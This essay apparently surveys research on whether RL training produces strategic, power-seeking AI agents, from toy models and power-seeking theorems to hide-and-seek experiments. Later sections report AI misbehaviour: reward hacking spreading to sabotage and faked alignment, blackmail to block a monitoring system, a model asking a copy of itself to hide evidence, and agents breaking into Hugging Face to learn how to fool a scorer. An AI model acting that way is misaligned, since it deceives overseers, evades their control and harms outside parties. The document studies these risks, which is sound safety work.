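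Greenblatt still expects environments to matter. He estimates that \$1 billion, which the industry could plausibly spend, would buy 100,000 environments at \$10,000 each. Training on one hard software task might cost \$10 to \$1,000 in computing, so it could make sense to spend a similar amount on creating the task.

One objection is that AI will soon build its own environments, which would train better AI, which would build better environments. Greenblatt replies that AI will help people make mediocre environments long before it can make excellent ones by itself, so he expects any acceleration to be gradual. Agent-World fits this expectation. An openly available model built nearly 2,000 environments with little human help, but the quality checks were loose and the gains shrank as the number of environments grew.

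Whether progress is above trend also depends on which trend one extends. In the LessWrong discussion of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a commenter noted that reaching an eight-hour horizon in March 2027 would match the slower trend that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, but would be a slowdown compared with 2024 and 2025. AI passed eight hours about a year earlier than that, well ahead of the slower trend and roughly in line with the more recent one. If RL in better environments helped cause the faster growth since 2024, then even staying on the recent trend depends on a large contribution from those environments.

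Greenblatt has since become less confident that progress will stay steady. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also expects that by the end of 2026, AI will have a time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Developers can build environments most easily for these tasks, so we would expect AI to do especially well on them if environments matter a great deal. But these tasks are also easy to divide into parts, so we can't tell from this how much the environments contributed.

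### How open-ended these environments are

Text and tool environments can provide an enormous variety of tasks, but each task is usually closed. Agent-World draws its themes and data from the web, so its supply of material grows as people create more, unlike XLand's. But the gains shrank after the first 500 environments, which suggests that a small model, at least, had less to learn from later ones. The collection may therefore not meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Li and colleagues report that researchers have established ways to check whether generated environments are correct, but have done much less work on measuring how diverse, complex or realistic they are.

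In all of this training, the agent's goals come from a person, a program or another language model. In Agent-World, the agent's failures influence which tasks come next, but the agent doesn't choose the tasks. In self-play, it faces new problems because its opponent changes, but the object of the game stays the same. People in an open-ended world also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and this training gives an agent little practice at that.

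Designers also decide when an episode ends. Xi and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 turns in training, depending on the environment, and Agent-World limited each attempt to 80,000 tokens. When episodes are this short, an agent has little reason to take actions whose benefits come slowly.

The checker rewards only what it can detect. In the calendar example, the hidden tests would give full marks to a repair that no other programmer could understand or that created a security hole. They might also reward a program that recognised the test dates and returned the expected answers, which would be reward hacking. In Agent-World, a language model judges some answers against a list of requirements, so an agent could go unrewarded for a sensible solution that the list doesn't cover. Developers can add more tests, but much of the work people do has no agreed test.

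GRPO adds another limitation because it compares several attempts at the same task, so each attempt has to begin from the same state. After the model repairs the calendar program, the program returns to its broken state for the next attempt. The model therefore doesn't have to keep working with its repairs from earlier attempts, including the bad ones, as a programmer at a company would.

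## Whether long tasks select for strategic agents

Agents gain little by planning far ahead when their training episodes are short. Ngo expects longer tasks to favour strategic agents. Whether they would depends on how much better a strategic agent scores than one with good habits, and on whether training can produce such an agent.

### When fetching a tool pays

In the berry-picking example, weaving a basket paid off only if the horizon was long enough. A slightly different version shows exactly how long it has to be. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by gathering berries by hand. It can instead spend three steps fetching a rake, which earns nothing, and then earn 2 per step. In an episode of $T$ steps, the rake is worth fetching if

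$$2(T-3) > T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T>6$$

In a 10-step episode, fetching the rake earns 14 and gathering by hand earns 10. If the episode never ends, the discount factor $\gamma$ decides the matter:

$$\frac{2\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma>\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.79$$

Longer preparation is worthwhile to an agent only if its discount factor $\gamma$ is closer to 1. If doubling the harvest took 300 steps of preparation, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.9977. If designers choose a lower value, the agent gains nothing by preparing, however rich the environment is.

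Suppose only half of the 10-step worlds contain a rake, and the agent can see at the start whether there is one. An agent that goes looking for a rake regardless wastes three steps in the worlds without one and then gathers by hand.

| Policy | Rake present | No rake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fetch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always set off to fetch | 14 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Check, then decide | 14 | 10 | 12 |

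Variety favors the flexible agent here only because checking for the rake takes no steps. If checking took one step, the agent that checks would earn 12 or 9, and its average of 10.5 would be no better than the average for the agent that always sets off.

Small advantages are also hard to distinguish from luck. The agent that always sets off earns 0.5 more on average than the one that never does, but its returns vary between 7 and 14. That advantage would take about 200 episodes to reach twice its standard error. The agent that checks for free has an advantage of 2 and steadier returns, so about four episodes would be enough. A long plan that helps only slightly may therefore have little effect on what an agent learns.

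None of this requires planning. An agent that follows the rule "if there is a rake, fetch it" averages 12, and no planner could do better. The rule fails only when the worlds vary in ways it doesn't cover. Suppose every world has a rake, but in half of them fetching it takes six steps, so an agent that fetches it earns only 8. An agent following the rule then averages 11, while one that works out whether each trip is worthwhile still averages 12. A second rule about distance would close the gap. But with hundreds of tools, crops and distances, the list of rules would become very long, while the planner could keep using the same calculation.

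### Learning to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses when training will produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that searches through possible actions or plans for the one that best meets some objective. Training on tic-tac-toe doesn't select for mesa-optimisers, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

Their model compares two ways of finding good behaviour. Training can do the work in advance by tuning habits for each situation, or it can build a search procedure that does the work when a situation arises. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Suppose there are $N$ situations, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can supply $P$ bits in total. Building a procedure that contributes $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$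 bits. The amount of work applied to each situation is then

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Training has to divide its tuning among all the situations, but the search procedure provides its full benefit in each one. Suppose training can supply 10,000 bits, and a procedure that provides 20 bits in each situation takes 1,000 bits to build.

| Number of situations | Habits only | Habits and search |
|---|---|---|
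| 10 | 1,000 bits each | 920 bits each |
| 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 29 |

With these invented numbers, search is worth building once there are more than 50 situations. An open-ended environment keeps producing new situations, so the model gives Ngo's argument some theoretical support. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution had to tune for every condition they might meet, while animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behaviour on the spot.

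They describe this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. Real situations have a great deal in common, so a thousand of them might amount to far fewer distinct ones. The model also assumes that training can find the search procedure. But training improves a network in small steps, and an incomplete search procedure may be useless. This is the obstacle in Ngo's hard paths hypothesis.

Other features of training can make search more or less likely:

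- Pressure towards simplicity favours search. Listing every turn in a very long maze takes more information than describing a method for solving mazes, so even training on a single maze could produce a general solver.
- Limits on computation at the moment of acting favour habits, because searching takes time. Memory makes search easier by letting the system save intermediate results.
- Built-in search reduces the need to learn it. Programs that play Go already come with a procedure for looking ahead, so the network only has to learn to judge positions and suggest moves.
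- People in the environment may favour search. A system that has to predict people who plan might reuse the same machinery to make plans of its own.

Language models that reason at length before acting have more room to search than most networks had in 2019.

Learning to search wouldn't make a system fully agentic. A chess program searches through huge numbers of moves without any goal beyond the board. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Ngo has a related objection to their definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. He asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents, and notes that the definition doesn't distinguish a person making plans from a simple procedure that keeps taking the best nearby step.

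### Keeping options open

Some things, such as money, help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps the agent's options open. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Their theorems concern Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In these processes, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state.

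A simple example is an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time and can go left or right. Going left shuts it down for good, while going right lets it choose between two places, A and B, and stay there forever. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six orders. Going left is best only in the two orders that give shutdown the 3, and going right is best in the other four. With nine places on the right and ten different rewards, going right would be best in 90% of the orders.

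To define "most" in their theorems, Turner and colleagues roughly do the following: they take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its values to different states. Whenever going left is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes going right best, so at least as many of the reassigned functions favour going right as going left.

They measure an agent's power in state $s$ as

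$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest return the agent could get from $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, averages over many possible reward functions and converts the total to a rate per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the higher of two random rewards.

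How much an agent gains from keeping its options open depends on how heavily it weighs future rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next state counts, so the agent gains nothing from having more choices later. With independent random rewards, left and right are then equally likely to be best. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. In Pac-Man, for example, if we keep the game's rules but change what earns reward, most reward functions still make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues, who use this example, conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

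The theorems assume that the agent observes everything and that its policy is optimal. Turner later showed in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that similar results hold for nearly optimal policies. The 2019 theorems also require a kind of symmetry, in which the futures on one side of the fork include a copy of those on the other. In some environments, gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

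The theorems are also hard to apply to training because developers don't pick a reward function at random from all the ways of reassigning its values. They could reward an agent for shutting down on request, although Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find rewards that avoid all bad incentives. If every training episode ends after 10 steps whatever the agent does, training gives it no reason to try to survive beyond the tenth. We can use the theorems to work out which behaviour would be best for an agent with a given goal, but not to predict which goals or abilities training will produce.

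### Why competent agents need a world model

Planning requires some knowledge of what actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have that knowledge, even if its designers never gave it a separate component for predicting the world. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. Other researchers use the term for different things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

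The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can have up to $n$ stages, such as getting the rake, then reaching the bushes, then filling a bucket. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Its choices then reveal an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability, with an error of at most

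$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a true probability of 0.5 and an agent fails 10% of the time, the maximum error is about 0.25 when $n=10$ and 0.07 when $n=101$. Even an agent that fails more often must have an accurate model if it can handle goals with enough stages.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. Suppose shaking a bush sometimes drops a berry. We offer the agent a choice between getting at least seven berries in ten shakes and getting fewer than seven, and it picks "at least seven". When we raise the number to eight, it picks "fewer than eight". A competent agent would switch there if the bush drops a berry on about 70% of shakes, so we can estimate that rate from the agent's choices alone.

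Richens and colleagues show that a short-sighted agent, which only has to reach goals with its very next action, can be optimal for every such goal without its policy putting any limits on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The researchers also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

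Like Turner's theorems, this one assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world. It also assumes that the rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to build a model.

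An agent's model can still have large gaps. The error allowed for a very rare event can exceed the event's probability, so the agent could know its orchard very well and know nothing about landslides. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result that agents that have to cope with changed environments must also learn what causes what. In one orchard, it may be enough to know that red berries are ripe. If somebody paints the berries in the next orchard, the agent also has to know that ripeness causes the colour, and not the reverse. This result gives environment scaling some theoretical support.

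Ngo predicted in 2020 that an AGI trained without an explicit model would still end up planning with an implicit one. The theorem supports the prediction of an implicit model by showing that the agent's policy contains the information, but it doesn't show that the agent plans by using that information to compare possible futures. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem.

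Richens and colleagues suggest that their result might also explain how humans' wide range of mental abilities arose, without giving a special role to social life or uncertain food supplies. An ancestor that could die from one wrong turn would have needed a good world model just to find its way around. This would explain why flexible animals need world models, but not why humans became so much more intelligent than chimpanzees, which also have to navigate.

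### What reward leaves undecided

As with Ngo's maths-solving AI, training may not determine what a capable strategist wants. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects a system by its outputs, so any objective that leads to the same outputs in training scores equally well. They imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If the doors in later mazes are blue, an agent that seeks red things will skilfully find its way to red objects instead of doors.

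In another example, a cleaning robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. Vacuuming the floor is the easiest way to get dust during training, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. A third robot wants as little matter as possible to exist and cleans the floor because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. It would stop cleaning if its world model improved enough to correct this belief.

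The same goes for long-term strategy. An agent might fetch the rake because it wants as many berries as possible, because it likes rakes, or because it always fetches the rake at the start of an episode. All three agents would earn 14 in a world that contains a rake.

One reply is that the agent's motive doesn't matter much to the claim about agency. The agent must be good at pursuing its goals to earn the reward, whatever those goals are, so training still selects for planning and flexibility. This seems right for tasks that habits can't handle. But it doesn't show that the agent will have large-scale goals, another of Ngo's six traits.

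Under Turner's theorems, gaining power is useful for most goals. If many motives fit the training, and training picks among them roughly at random, the agent will probably seek power. But training might instead favour goals that are easy to learn or closely tied to the training tasks, and many of those could be satisfied without extra power.

### Building, thinking and competing

How strongly training selects for strategic agents also depends on the kind of task. Ngo has discussed three scenarios for training AGI: many agents compete, a single agent builds things, or a system works on tasks that only involve processing information.

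Building rewards foresight because early mistakes can be hard to fix later. An agent that puts up walls before checking the ground may have to start again. But the ground doesn't change in response to the builder's methods, so a method that works once will usually keep working. A good routine is enough if the materials and sites are similar, but the agent may have to learn to design if they vary a lot.

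Tasks such as answering questions and proving theorems can also take many steps. A mathematician may prove several minor results to use in the main proof. But such steps give an AI no practice at acquiring money, tools or allies. The pressure towards agency should increase if the AI can also run programs, order experiments or ask people for help, because it then has resources to manage.

Competition should select most strongly for strategic agents, because rivals learn. Quanta Magazine (2019) compares hide-and-seek training to a miniature arms race, in which a player has to find a new plan whenever an opponent's strategy succeeds. *Emergent Tool Use from Multiagent Autocurricula*, which describes the same agents, presents evidence that competition may scale better to increasingly complex environments than intrinsic motivation, which rewards agents for exploring.

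Rivals complicate the decision in the berry-picking example. Suppose there is only one rake, and whoever reaches it first earns 14. Any others who race for it waste three steps and earn 7. If the contestants are equally fast, an agent that races against one rival averages 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it would get by staying put. Against two rivals it averages only about 9.3, so it should stay put. Each agent's best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, and they are making the same calculation.

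Competition doesn't always make agents more ruthless. Suppose two agents could share a map to richer bushes instead of fighting over a rake. One spends three steps fetching the map while the other gathers by hand. Then both earn 2 per step, so the one who fetched the map ends with 14 and the other with 17. Each would rather let the other fetch it, but if both wait, they get only 10 each. If they take turns over many episodes, each averages 15.5. An agent that remembers earlier episodes and refuses to share with freeloaders could sustain this cooperation. Such cooperation can't develop in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because there is nothing to share.

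Cooperation may even favour agents that are less strategic in some ways. A partner who keeps promises out of habit can be more attractive than one who works out each time whether they would gain by cheating. Ngo notes that some human altruism isn't aimed at consequences, so interaction between agents can weaken consequentialism, one of the traits he associates with agency, while strengthening others.

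He also suggests that a group can be more agentic than any of its members. Agents trained mainly to work together might jointly pursue a goal that none of them could plan for alone. Competition within the group would make it less coherent, but could lead each member to seek more influence in the short term. Humanity took over the world without a unified plan, mainly because many people made slightly better tools or explored slightly further than their neighbours. AI systems could likewise gain a great deal of power together even if training never produced an individual that planned years ahead.

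### Is research easier than having goals?

Ngo's hope of avoiding strong agency rests partly on Moravec's paradox, that what is hard for people is often easy for machines. Formal mathematics feels hard because our ancestors never needed it, but it may not require especially complex machinery. Walking and seeing feel easy because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining them, and Ngo thinks goals and desires could be more like walking. He argues that understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us because our ancestors were selected for acting on what they understood. A machine could perhaps learn to understand the world without learning to change it.

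However, a system that pursues a goal may not be hard to build. A short program can search for checkmate without anything like human desire. Hunger, fear and ambition may well depend on complicated mechanisms that took a long time to evolve, but an AI might not need them to plan. If so, Moravec's paradox would give us reason to doubt that machines will have human emotions, but little reason to doubt that they will be agentic.

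Research might also require more persistence than answering questions, because a researcher whose experiment fails has to find another way to reach the same result. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he once expected language models to stay useful without becoming goal-directed, so that people could rely on them without worrying about their goals. He still thinks this was largely true of the models that existed, but now believes that a system capable of research would need some degree of goal-directedness. He also no longer thinks RL is more likely than other kinds of training to make a highly capable system goal-directed.

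If Gillen is right, developers who want automated research can't avoid agency just by avoiding RL on long tasks. His argument is informal, though, and the degree of goal-directedness matters. A system could try one approach after another to settle a question in chemistry without having any goal beyond that question. It would need flexibility and some ability to plan, but not the large-scale goals that would lead it to seek power over people.

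### From short episodes to larger goals

Company directors and governments may have to think decades ahead. No training episode lasts that long, so goals on that scale would have to come from generalisation. Ngo thinks they might, because an intelligent agent can apply what it has learned to larger-scale situations that resemble its training. An agent rewarded for collecting resources in a small world might come to want as many resources as possible, and one that trained against rivals might keep trying to outcompete them. He compares this to a person who discovers that their whole life was a simulation and steps out into a similar but larger world, where they would probably still want good food and close relationships.

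The same process could also keep goals small. In a discussion of his 2020 report, Ngo gave the example of ordering a coffee. Ordering ten would make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but most people would never consider it, even if they didn't care about the money, because they want to "get a coffee" rather than maximise the probability of having one. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table won't try to bring about world peace if that turns out to be necessary, but will conclude that something odd has happened and give up. Ngo thinks of large-scale goals as ones that a person or machine pursues even outside their usual context. Some people have such goals, and he is unsure whether an AGI would develop them by default.

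Suppose we train the agent in the rake example in 10-step episodes and then let it run for a million steps. It might fetch the rake and gather berries as before, plant an orchard that will take years to bear fruit, or stop after ten steps because it considers the job finished. All of these policies would have fetched the rake and earned 14 during training, so training did not select between them.

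An agent's skills may not extend as far as its goals. AdA, for example, kept improving for only about twice as many trials as it had in training. An agent that wanted to influence the next century but could plan only a few hours ahead would be much less dangerous than one with the same goal that could plan decades ahead. However, general methods such as breaking a problem into parts and writing down intermediate results could let an agent handle tasks much longer than any it met in training.

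Ngo expects developers to try to make AI systems work over longer periods because many valuable jobs require it. A system that runs a company has to compare actions by their effects over years, even if training it in episodes that long is impractical.

### The market for agents

Ngo expects economic pressure towards agency. This pressure should be strongest for broad tasks, where it is most valuable for an AI to find methods its developers never trained it to use. Even a system that only answers questions might be more helpful if it wanted its users to understand the world, because it could then notice that a user had asked the wrong question or that an accurate answer would mislead them.

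Within training, an RL algorithm can favour planning only as far ahead as the reward reaches. But a company can also compare finished systems, see which one managed a six-month project best and use the same training methods for its successor. If companies keep doing this, their systems could become better at long-range strategy even if every training episode ends within a day.

Agents may also make themselves more agentic. Ngo points out that greater agency helps an agent achieve its goals, so an agent that could modify itself would have a reason to increase its agency, much as people try to become more disciplined.

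Developers have reasons to avoid building strategic agents. Customers may not want a system that pursues their instructions in unexpected ways, and one that needs constant supervision saves them less work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each system to a narrow range of tasks and combining many such systems into a service as capable as a general system. Less variety in training should make search less likely to develop, but someone has to coordinate the systems, and a company that gives this job to another AI again needs broad, long-range planning.

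Ngo's economic argument depends on the assumption that serious problems with controlling AI appear only when AGI is close. If they appear earlier, a less agentic system might be the better product. He believes most safety researchers would prefer to develop less agentic systems first and use them to help make later, more agentic ones safe. A company that did this would still face competition from companies that didn't, unless customers or regulators penalized agency enough to outweigh its usefulness.

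## What trained agents do

We can often calculate whether planning ahead would earn an agent more reward, but researchers have to study how trained agents behave to learn whether they plan. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a useful early case because its agents learned to use tools without being directly rewarded for it.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The simulated arena contained movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

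Each episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents played against copies of themselves.

| New behaviour | Total episodes played |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early training |
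| Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

Seekers began riding boxes after the hide-and-seek game had run for about 91 billion steps. Baker and colleagues had expected the two sides to stop developing new strategies once the hiders locked the ramps. Riding a box worked only because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

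Competition seems to have mattered more than the objects in the arena. Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the same kind of world and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when only new box positions counted as unfamiliar, but much less when everything an agent could observe counted. The hide-and-seek agents learned to move boxes without a reward that singled out box positions. But the researchers doubt that their game would produce a seventh strategy, so even this contest probably runs out of new challenges eventually.

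### Planning or accumulated habits

A hider that builds a shelter gets no reward while building it but benefits later, like an agent that fetches a rake before gathering berries. Locking the ramps is more impressive because it prevents a move the seekers haven't made yet, which we would call planning ahead if a child did it.

The amount of practice suggests instead that the seekers' network learned to use ramps by trial and error over millions of games, so no seeker had to think of the strategy during a game. After shelters appeared, seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn it. A seeker that understood ramps and could imagine climbing over a wall should have needed far fewer.

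The walls, boxes and team sizes changed from one episode to the next, so the agents weren't repeating fixed movements. When the researchers reduced this variety, fewer strategies emerged. The agents probably learned flexible routines that they could adapt to each layout.

An agent that understands boxes and ramps should be able to use them for a new purpose. To test this, the researchers trained hide-and-seek agents further on five other tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch or rewarded for exploring.

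| New task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each side of a wall | Slightly worse than agents rewarded for exploring |
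| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents trained from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues think the agents had learned their skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse. They suspect that the gains on the other tasks came from better representations of what the agents saw, and they expect more varied environments to produce skills that transfer better. The later XLand agents, which trained on far more varied games, benefited much more from prior training.

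Hide-and-seek therefore supports part of Ngo's argument. Competition selected for behaviour whose benefits come later, including tool use, but it did not clearly produce agents that could work out new strategies for themselves.

### Instrumental goals in language models

Language agents can explain their plans in words, which makes signs of agency easier to see but also easier to misread. In 2023 Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games for measuring whether agents behave less ethically to earn more reward. They compared agents trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to language models that followed prompts. This was an early attempt to study ruthless strategy in rich social situations, but the two kinds of agent differ in much more than whether they were trained with RL.

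He et al. (2025) asked whether language models trained with RL are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A difference between finished models may not be due to RL, since the models may also differ in size, data and earlier training.

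Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by testing one openly released model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. Finally, it trained with RL on tasks such as maths and coding, where a program could check the answers. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the instrumental behaviour being tested.

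| Stage of training | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 (25%) |
| After DPO | 29 (38%) |
| RL, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| RL, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| End of RL | 9 (12%) |

Most of the rise came before RL began, and by the end of RL the rate was lower than at the start of RL. A larger model from the same family also had a lower rate after RL (22%) than after imitating examples (36%).

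The results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 69% of the responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. RL often lengthens a model's reasoning, so some of the late decline could come from responses that were cut off before describing what the model would do.

Some scenarios also encourage the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is in charge of a project that has fallen behind, and it is told that its boss may replace it and cares only about results. A model that writes a misleading report may only be playing the role the prompt suggests. Alparslan and colleagues report that harmful wording and similar features of the prompts didn't explain the change during training, but these features could still affect the overall rate of the behaviour.

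Training on maths and coding also gave the model little reason to learn instrumental behaviour. The study is therefore good evidence that RL doesn't always increase such behaviour, but it provides little evidence about RL on long tasks where extra resources would help.

### When reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that had learned to exploit flaws in their coding environments also misbehaved in other settings. The models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault spreads into broad misbehaviour.

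In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would often fail, and hinted in the prompt at ways to pass without solving the problem. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Other models trained on a repaired version of the environment.

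The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system to monitor it. In another, a trading assistant could get its own programme expanded by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The models that had learned to hack behaved worse than those that hadn't.

Framing a colleague to gain influence looks like the power-seeking that Turner's theorems describe, but the training can't have selected for it directly. Each episode was a coding problem, with no colleagues to frame and no influence to gain. The run also lasted only 24 training steps, which is very little time to build a new ability to scheme, so the model had probably learned much of what it needed from human text.

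A remedy called inoculation prompting supports this explanation. Researchers add a statement to the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them, but in Jose and Stastny's experiments it behaved about as well in other situations as models that had never learned to hack. This result makes more sense if the model had linked cheating with being a bad character and the prompt removed that link. If practice at winning by any means had instead made the model generally ruthless, it is hard to see why permission would prevent this.

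Others have found inoculation prompting less reliable. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny tried a more lasting remedy, training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. This also failed. The model's answers about reward hacking became favorable, but after it learned to hack, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

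Prompts can also determine whether a model hacks at all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two Qwen models that trained with a sentence encouraging them to use a loophole. They used the loophole almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence. A model can therefore cheat often because it is following a particular instruction, without any lasting change in what it tries to do.

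### Cheating on long tasks

Cheating has also made it hard to measure how long a task the newest models can complete. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden shortcuts more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

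| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

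Cheating often makes a long task short, so completing a 270-hour task by cheating isn't strong evidence that a model can plan far ahead. It does show that the model can look for unexpected ways to get a result, and some of Sol's attempts required it to gather information first. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. A future model that seemed better behaved might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

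### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

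Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They believed that the scorer would check how they reached their answers, although METR understands that OpenAI had not set this up. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

If METR is right, breaking into another company was an instrumental goal for the agents, several steps away from their final goal of getting a pass. The attack might give them information about the scorer, which might help them fool it into passing them. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

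The agents kept up their projects for days. One of them became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen records, METR found an agent working on something that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that might have kept them from passing, because the results would help the group. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which fits well with Ngo's suggestion that a group might be more agentic than its members.

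None of this shows which part of the agents' training was responsible. METR's investigation examined their behaviour in July but not earlier incidents during training. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI analysing more than a thousand very long records. They had to rely heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and these were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular RL runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

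### The six traits

The table compares the hide-and-seek agents with the language agents, mainly those in the July attack, on Ngo's six traits. It describes what the agents did, which doesn't establish what they wanted or which stage of training caused this behavior.

| Trait | Hide-and-seek agents | Language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Not shown: no test examined it | Shown: agents reasoned about how a scorer would judge their own records |
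| Planning | Partly shown: they prepared in advance, perhaps by routine | Shown: they divided work lasting several days into projects |
| Consequentialism | Partly shown: training favoured actions with later benefits | Partly shown: many chose actions for their effect on the score, but some may have joined because others had |
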